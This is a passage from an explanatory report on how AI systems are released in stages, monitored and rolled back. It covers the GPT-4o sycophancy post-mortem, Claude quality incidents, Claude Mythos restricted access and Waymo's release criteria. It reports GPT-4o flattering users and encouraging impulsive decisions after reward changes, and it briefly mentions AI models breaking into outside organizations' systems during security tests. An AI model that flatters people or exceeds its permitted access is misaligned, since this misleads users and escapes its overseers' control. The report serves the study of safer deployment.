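A rollback changes how the next request is handled but does not undo what the software has already done. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this point about agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. If the shop's assistant has paid a thief or cancelled an order for something now out of stock, restoring the old version will not recover the money or the order. The new version may also have written false notes in customers' records, which the old version will read and act on. Stopping an agent can also do harm if it has cancelled a customer's order but not yet placed the replacement.

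Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested six rounds of upgrades to a simulated robot. When they installed every upgrade immediately, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With staged checks, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Shadow runs exposed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. But when a new version's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback worked in only 79.8% of cases. A real robot would probably be harder to restore, because it might have dropped something, and rolling back the software wouldn't undo that.

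Delaying irreversible actions is safer. Suppose a faulty version of the shop's assistant wrongly approves 20 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, during the canary. That costs $800 a day, and would cost $16,000 a day after full release. If the shop waits 48 hours before paying, it can cancel every bad refund it finds in that time. Honest customers have to wait too, so the shop might hold only large refunds or those going to a new bank card.

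### Powerful models for a few organizations first

AI companies have also used staged access for models that could harm people who never use them. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two outside researchers had released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI also could not reverse any of its releases, because anyone could keep a copy.

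On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 50 organizations that maintain important software and kept the model's weights private, so it could still withdraw access. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed with the decision to restrict access.

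Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were serious, so the model was better at finding real flaws than at rating their severity.

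Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, only 75 had been patched by May 22. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic concluded that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for powerful models. In an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

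Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would get access. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that a week later the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Many of the flaws from the spring were probably still open. Anthropic had learned a lot from the restricted stage about how quickly defenders could repair software, but much less about misuse, because it had chosen partners who wanted to prevent attacks. Testers can imitate attackers, but a company can't learn how real attackers respond to its safeguards until they have access.

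### When the right answer arrives late

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring after release into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people experience it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. Ordinary software monitoring tools cover only a small part of this. Experts agreed that monitoring was necessary, but they had few validated methods and hadn't settled how often to monitor or how much to automate. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't test any methods, so the shop can use their work to list what to watch but not to decide how many conversations to review.

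The shop knows immediately how long a reply took, but may not learn until later whether the reply was right. For example, it has to wait a week to see whether a customer writes again. A bank may learn of a fraudulent payment only when the customer reads a statement a month later. If the assistant refuses a valid refund and the customer gives up, the shop's records never show the mistake, so counting only known outcomes would make the assistant look better than it is. To find such mistakes, the shop can have employees review a random sample of refusals. If they review 200 and find that 10% are wrong, the true error rate for all refusals is probably between 6% and 14%.

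Drift also takes different forms, which call for different repairs. Each of these could happen at the shop in December:

| What changes | Can a check of the inputs detect it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Customers start asking about customs charges | Yes, at once | Add customs questions to the tests and instructions |
| The shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 | No, because the questions look the same | Correct the instructions |
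| A courier's data feed switches from dollars to cents | Yes, at once | Repair the feed |

A common type of drift detector splits a window of recent results into an older and a newer part and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. If it tracks errors, it can catch all three problems once the right answers arrive, but it can't identify which one occurred. If a team responds to the courier's faulty feed by retraining, its model will learn that everything costs 100 times as much.

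### Alarms, complaints and privacy

A monitoring system that checks many measures will often raise false alarms. If the shop checks 50 measures every hour, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 12 false alarms a day. If a real problem occurs once a month, only about one alarm in 360 will be real. KL and colleagues found that engineers stop investigating when most alarms are false, and that a noisy check can be worse than none.

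A stricter threshold that cuts the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.01% per check leaves the shop with fewer than four false alarms a month. To keep the same chance of detecting a real change, each check needs only about twice as much data, so a problem that took an hour to detect now takes about two. That delay is acceptable for a slight rise in complaints but not for leaked addresses. Thresholds also need regular review. KL and colleagues describe checks that no longer measured what they were meant to measure because the service had changed.

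Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, as they did with Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, but they are a poor guide to how common a fault is. If one in 50 affected customers complains, ten complaints mean about 500 affected customers. The company seldom knows that proportion, though, and customers don't report errors they haven't noticed.

The people who give feedback also differ from those who don't. Xia and colleagues describe an A/B test in which Microsoft's Word app for Android opened documents in a view that made editing easier. Most users who sent feedback said they liked it. Engagement rose among people who edited documents, who made up only about 30% of users, but fell among those who only read. The number of users who switched to the other view within five seconds of opening a document rose by 13%. Microsoft redesigned the feature.

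Reading more conversations would help with many of these problems, but the conversations contain addresses, payment details and sometimes medical information. European data protection law limits what companies may do with such data. Microsoft replaces identifying details in Office's diagnostic data with codes, and the data has gaps when a device is offline. If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, it protects customers from a later data breach, but it can't check what the assistant told someone who complains after six weeks. It could keep a short record of each decision, such as "refund refused, outside return period", and delete the rest. That would be enough to count refusals, but not to tell whether the assistant had misunderstood the customer.

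### Retrain, alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious policy than retraining a monitored model on recent data whenever it gets worse. The policy retrains only if a detector has found drift, the right answers are available for at least 70% of the planned training data, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If drift appears but the other conditions fail, it alerts a person. Each retrained model first handles 20% of the inputs and then all of them, and the policy restores the old model if the new one does worse or the data look corrupted.

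They compared this policy with simpler ones on 13 streams of data, eight real and five that they had altered to include known changes. Each policy gained a point for every correct prediction and lost points for every retraining, alert and rollback. The cautious policy did not always win, although they had expected it to. When a retraining reduced the score as much as one wrong prediction did, a policy that retrained on a fixed schedule or at every drift alarm had or tied for the best score on every stream. On data about 539,383 flights, for example, the cautious policy scored about 302,000, retraining at every alarm scored 331,000, and never retraining scored 290,000. Removing the canary raised the cautious policy's score on 11 of the 13 streams.

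The cautious policy did better when retraining carried a heavy penalty. When each retraining counted as much as 100 wrong predictions, it beat the policy of retraining at every alarm on five streams. On the altered streams, it also retrained before any real change an eighth to a third as often as that policy. But on the stream meant to show the value of rollback, which had subtly corrupted data, it rolled back and still did worse than the policies that simply retrained.

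This is good evidence against putting every cheap update through a long canary release. It applies less to the shop's assistant, because the scoring treats all errors alike, so paying a thief would count the same as misjudging a flight delay. The main results also come from small decision-tree models, which are much cheaper to retrain than a language model.

The study's policy is also slow, because it waits for right answers once before retraining and once in each of the two canary stages. If those answers arrive after a delay of d, a full update takes at least 3d. The shop needs a week to learn whether a customer's problem stayed solved, so if customs questions began on December 1, a retrained assistant would pass its last check no earlier than December 22. The shop would do better to add the customs rules to the assistant's instructions on the first day, have employees check its replies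 to those questions before customers see them, and let it answer alone once they rarely need to correct it.

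## Releases that passed their checks and still failed

After a bad release, developers sometimes publish a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and why nobody caught it in time. OpenAI published one in 2025 about an update to its model GPT-4o, and Anthropic has published two about its Claude models. In all three cases, the company had run offline evaluations and other checks, and users complained before the company understood the problem.

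### An update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, which developers weight. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

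The other changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Suppose the old version flatters people in 2% of replies, and each of three changes multiplies that rate by 1.4. One change raises it to 2.8%, an increase that a test with 1,000 replies from each version would usually miss. All three raise it to about 5.5%, which the same test would almost always detect if it measured flattery.

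OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec included a rule against it. Its offline evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. The results of both were good, and people in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the model.

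*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a fuller account of that choice. OpenAI had A/B-tested a handful of candidates, and users of one called HH were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed it outside the formal test, but the newspaper describes a much more specific warning.

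Users complained as soon as they received the update. By Sunday, OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. The episode lasted about five days.

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish that flattery caused the crises, and HH was in use for only a few days, but they are a good reason to worry about GG.

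OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. A few days earlier, in a shorter explanation titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

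### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Later that year, Anthropic found faults in the software that runs its models. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that affected different Claude models at overlapping times.

From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers configured for very long inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to the way Anthropic distributed requests among servers greatly increased the share affected, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. A user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than the average user.

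About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is far higher than the 0.8% error rate per request, partly because programmers send many requests. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.8% and each request had been independent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one error.

The second bug, introduced on August 25, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from an attempt to fix an older fault. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software occasionally left out the most likely token when choosing the next one, because parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing the precision problem.

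The workaround had also been masking a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the server was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A test for the original fault could have passed, because engineers had fixed that fault.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and canary groups to check releases. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average can also hide a fault confined to a few servers. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those fail. The overall score falls by only 0.64 percentage points, and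 the team would need roughly 16,000 questions to detect the drop reliably, even with a paired comparison. If the team scored each group of servers separately, a few dozen questions would reveal the fault.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Privacy controls also restricted access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the failures they were trying to reproduce.

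Engineers fixed the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix on Anthropic's own service by September 16, six weeks after the bug appeared. On September 2 they had rolled back the change behind the second bug, and they rolled back the change behind the third bug model by model until September 12. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17.

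Anthropic then replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers customers use and to build tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic received another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes to the product around the model.

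On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long periods of thinking had made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company restored the default to high on April 7.

The second change affected the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic tried to make sessions cheaper to resume after an hour's break by deleting old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, so it repeated itself and made odd choices.

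This bug got past reviews by people and software, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions where staff might have noticed it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. They later asked two Claude models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

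On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

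For the first of the three Claude Code quality problems, Anthropic's internal evaluations had shown slightly worse results at medium effort. Anthropic accepted the loss in return for much shorter waits, but misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* therefore overstates the evaluations' failure when it concludes that they and staff use caught none of the three problems.

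Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits and promised to have more staff use the public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the standing instructions, and to add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude servers, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
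| What changed | Reward signals, memory and data | Routing, server settings and choice of tokens | Reasoning effort, stored reasoning and instructions |
| Checks that missed the problem | Offline evaluations, safety tests and A/B test | Benchmarks, spot checks and canaries | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use and offline evaluations |
| Warning before release | Expert testers' unease | None reported | Slightly lower scores at medium effort |
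| Who noticed after release | Users, at once | Users, from early August | Users, from early March |
| How long it lasted | About five days | About six weeks | Nearly seven weeks |
| Main change afterwards | Behaviour can block a launch | Continuous evaluation on live servers | Broader evaluations and gradual rollouts |

### Would more evaluation have been enough?

Better evaluation would probably have caught the Claude Code instruction before release, since an evaluation did catch it afterwards. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that a paired test for losses only can be used to attribute an observed drop of as little as 0.3% to a real loss of accuracy. A 3-point drop is much easier to detect. If two versions disagree on 10% of questions, a test of about 700 questions has an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic could easily have run a test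 of that size, but the evaluation that revealed the drop was not in its original set, and more questions like those already in the set might not have helped.

OpenAI could have had a sycophancy evaluation for GPT-4o, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees that OpenAI should have had one, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what such a test would have shown. A test might find some flattery in every version, and the company would still have to decide how much was too much. A bad result also does not block a release if managers treat it as one number among many. According to *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), OpenAI was probably looking at something like hundreds of signals, most of them favourable.

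Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, doubts that adding tests will ever catch every fault before release. Each new kind of feedback in training can change any part of the model's behaviour, so in principle a team has to check all of it for new faults. People also find new uses for the product. OpenAI had not expected so many users to ask ChatGPT for personal advice, a use that made flattery much more dangerous than it would be in a coding assistant.

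A harmless example supports Hullman's point. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No sharp drop in an evaluation score revealed the change. A team could now test for this, but it would have had little reason to do so beforehand.

More testing has its own risks. In 2026, AI models broke into outside organizations' real systems during security tests, before anyone could use the results to decide on a release.

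The case for more evaluation is much stronger for the server bugs. Engineers knew that a request should get answers of the same quality whichever server handles it. They needed to run a sensitive comparison in the right place, which Anthropic has since promised to do. The case is weakest for personality and tone, where the team may not know what to measure until somebody complains.

### Giving testers and users the power to stop a release

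Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the biggest mistake in the GPT-4o case was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. According to Lambert, this happens because researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores and can easily believe that enough measurements give a complete picture. Testers who say that a model feels wrong have no measurement to support their objection.

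OpenAI also had commercial reasons to trust the numbers. By the time of the update, return visits had become an important measure at the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI introduced a safer model, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the model was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. Testers who can only advise are in a weak position against a target like that.

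But testers can be wrong too. Hullman doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable, or that they indicate how risky an update is. Suppose a company makes 50 releases a year, two of which are harmful, and its testers object to 80% of harmful releases and 10% of good ones. They will raise about six objections a year, and only one in four will concern a harmful release. If every objection blocked a release, the company would block about five good releases a year along with one or two harmful ones.

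A power to delay a release is easier to defend. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the rollback, so holding one for a few days would have done little harm. During that time, the team could have investigated the testers' unease by writing prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan, collecting answers from both versions, and asking people to mark undeserved praise without knowing which version wrote it. If the old version gave such praise 10% of the time and the new one 25%, the team would have needed about 100 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

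If that test finds nothing, a named person should still decide whether to release, and the company shouldn't judge that person's performance by product usage. Anyone who overrules the testers should have to write down why. OpenAI took a step towards this when it promised to block launches on qualitative signals, but it didn't say in its post-mortem who can block a launch or how many testers must object.

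Users usually see a fault only after release, so their reports are more useful for deciding when to withdraw a version than whether to release it. A company could commit beforehand to undoing every recent change that is easy to reverse if complaints about quality double for a day, and then investigating. On August 29, 2025, Anthropic would have reversed its change to request routing under that rule. The original bug would have remained, but it would probably have affected close to 0.8% of requests instead of rising to 16%. In 2026, Anthropic took nearly five weeks to restore a default setting that it could have changed back almost at once.

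Complaints that a model has got worse are often misleading. When Anthropic confirmed that a bug had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The result was less clear for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that an investigation of complaints found several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

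In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch describes finding a fault in a version of Codex that OpenAI had shipped a month before publishing its investigation. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, with instructions for reproducing it. This is one person's account and doesn't show how many of the complaints the fault explains. Still, not finding a cause is weak evidence that users are imagining things, just as a test without failures is weak evidence that a rare fault doesn't exist.

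Complaints are also a poor safeguard when nobody is watching the output. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer can see Claude Code doing badly and correct it, but a mistake in an automated process may not surface until several tasks later. A company whose product runs unattended therefore needs evaluations on the live system more than it needs a rule about complaints.

### What the post-mortems leave out

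All three accounts come from companies describing their own mistakes, and each company chose what to include. The newspaper investigation provides an outside check on OpenAI's account. The server bugs have had no comparable outside check, so readers cannot know whether anyone at Anthropic gave a warning that the post-mortem omits.

Some outside evidence about Claude Code doesn't fully match the official account. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports Laurenzo's finding that the model had begun reading less code before editing it and was making more mistakes. The shift began in late February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes on March 4. In early February, Anthropic had also begun letting the model choose how much to reason, which might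 explain the earlier start.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because the company had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning. That could explain an apparent fall in reasoning, but not why the model read fewer files before editing. Anthropic published its post-mortem nine days after Nolan's article. Some users said the company's earlier replies had left them feeling "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026), and one wrote that they did not trust Anthropic to have dealt with every issue. InfoQ reports that another user claimed the length limits were still in the instructions after Anthropic said it had removed them.

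Selection bias in published post-mortems is a bigger problem than omission. Companies rarely publish a post-mortem when testers dislike a release that turns out well, or when a manager cancels a release because testers disliked it. They can't publish one about a fault nobody has noticed. If OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about every update for a year, the account of the April failure could read the same, but their unease would have been worthless as a warning. A company could find out whether testers' unease predicts failures by recording each tester's verdict before every release and comparing it with the outcome, including for releases that went well.

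## Driverless cars: written criteria combined with road data

A driverless taxi company changes its software too often to put every version through a trial like MASAI, and a bad version can kill people before anyone rolls it back. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that carries passengers in several American cities, reviews each release candidate against written criteria, then compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By autumn 2025, its cars were crashing much less often than human drivers, but they were driving past stopped school buses.

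### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria the company uses. Five concern requirements and process, six concern how the release candidate is likely to perform, and one concerns monitoring on the road.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and process | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed every hazard and reduced those above the risk target |
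| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test |
| | Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each known bug could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve serious gaps in the requirements on time |
| Predicted performance | Collision avoidance | How the car copes when another road user creates the danger |
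| | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| | Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | How the car handles situations that could badly injure someone |
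| Field monitoring | Field safety | Whether new dangers have appeared on the road |

The first group resembles specification-led engineering. Engineers attach a measurable test to each requirement and assess the danger from any requirement that hasn't been met. A failed test doesn't necessarily block the release, but if the danger is above "very low", Waymo tracks the problem to a deadline.

The second group relies more on measurement. For collision avoidance, engineers might test what the candidate does when another car runs a red light. They compare the result with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. Each group of situations has its own pass mark. For predicted collision risk, they combine real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended.

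Checking compliance with traffic law takes three steps. For school buses, engineers could first turn the law into a requirement such as "stay stopped until the bus folds away its stop arm". They would then test the candidate in a set of bus scenarios with a minimum passing score, and finally estimate how often it breaks the rule per bus it meets.

These estimates draw on tests of the candidate and on road data from earlier versions whose behaviour is still relevant. Reusing the earlier data is a practical way to avoid restarting the count after every change. But Favarò and colleagues don't give a rule for deciding when old data still apply, and a small change can make those data irrelevant to a particular situation.

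### Approval with conditions

Three tiers of staff at Waymo take part in approving a release. Each method of evaluation has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board then decides. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation.

A separate team writes the safety case, which argues that this whole process is sound, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. The separation is useful, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

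The Safety Board also sets the terms of the release, using four controls:

- **Operating conditions:** The board can exclude conditions in which the car's performance is less certain, such as dense fog.
- **Phased rollout:** The release reaches the fleet in stages, with extra monitoring at first.
- **Mileage cap:** The board limits how far the fleet may drive.
- **Distribution by city:** The board can allow fewer miles in a city where, for example, heavy rain makes the risk harder to predict.

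A mileage cap limits harm even if the safety estimate has wide error bars. Suppose engineers are confident only that a release causes at most one serious-injury crash per 20 million miles. With a cap of 2 million miles, they should expect no more than 0.1 such crashes before the next review.

Alenezi's rule requires a candidate to meet a threshold on every measure, which would produce a clear pass or fail. Waymo's leaders instead weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion automatically takes priority. This lets them act on a worrying event that barely affects the scores. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked whole deployments. It also lets them approve a candidate with a weak result if they find the rest convincing.

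Outsiders can't tell how often that happens, because Waymo has published its criteria without the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes road crash data as the check on whether the predictions came true, and outsiders can examine much of that data.

### Crashes per million miles

The crash comparison is observational. Waymo counts crashes involving its cars when they had no human driver, regardless of fault, and divides by the miles they drove without one. It calculates the human rate from police reports and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.

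Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate in this example would make Waymo's cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

A journal paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles, and Waymo reported these results for all crash types:

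| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row implies three serious crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small number, the gap is too large for chance to explain. Treating the human rate as known, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and about 79% to 85% for injuries of any kind.

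Results for single cities are much less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but average drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. At that rate, they would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

The size of the improvement also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%.

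### How well the comparison holds up

The most obvious concern is that Waymo's own staff chose the methods. Waymo points out that the methods have been peer reviewed and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Its crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, requires by law. Leaving out an injury crash would therefore be risky for the company.

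Insurance data support the same conclusion. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. The study is only partly independent, since three of its six authors also worked on Waymo's crash studies. But the claims were made by people who have no reason to protect Waymo's record.

It is very important to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on similar roads, because the human injury crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix. Waymo therefore gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. It does raise the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.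 Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so errors of this size wouldn't reverse the result.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a later insurance study over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, even compared with recent models driven by people.

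Deaths are harder to assess. By the RAND calculation, even 271 million miles without a death would not quite be enough to show that Waymo's cars kill no more people than human drivers do. Waymo doesn't report a separate comparison for fatal crashes; it groups deaths with serious injuries. It has simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it likely that Waymo's cars reduce deaths, but a simulation designed by the developer is much weaker evidence than the injury data.

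The most serious limitation for release decisions is that the totals combine many software versions. Waymo replies that smaller samples would reveal less, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it judges each new version by the twelve criteria. These points are reasonable, but the totals still can't show whether a particular version is safe. In October 2025, NHTSA said the fleet drove about two million miles a week. A version used for nine weeks would cover 18 million miles and, at Waymo's usual rate, cause about 0.2 serious crashes. If it were ten times as dangerous, it would cause about two, and the overall reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to about 92%.

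### The school buses of Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. That incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its buses' cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found violations that none of its bus drivers had mentioned. Nineteen of them happened between August 19 and November 14, according to Hoodline's *austin schools blast waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025).

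| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo issues a release with a fault in how it handles school buses |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to deploy an urgent fix |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates the fleet in stages |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
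| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

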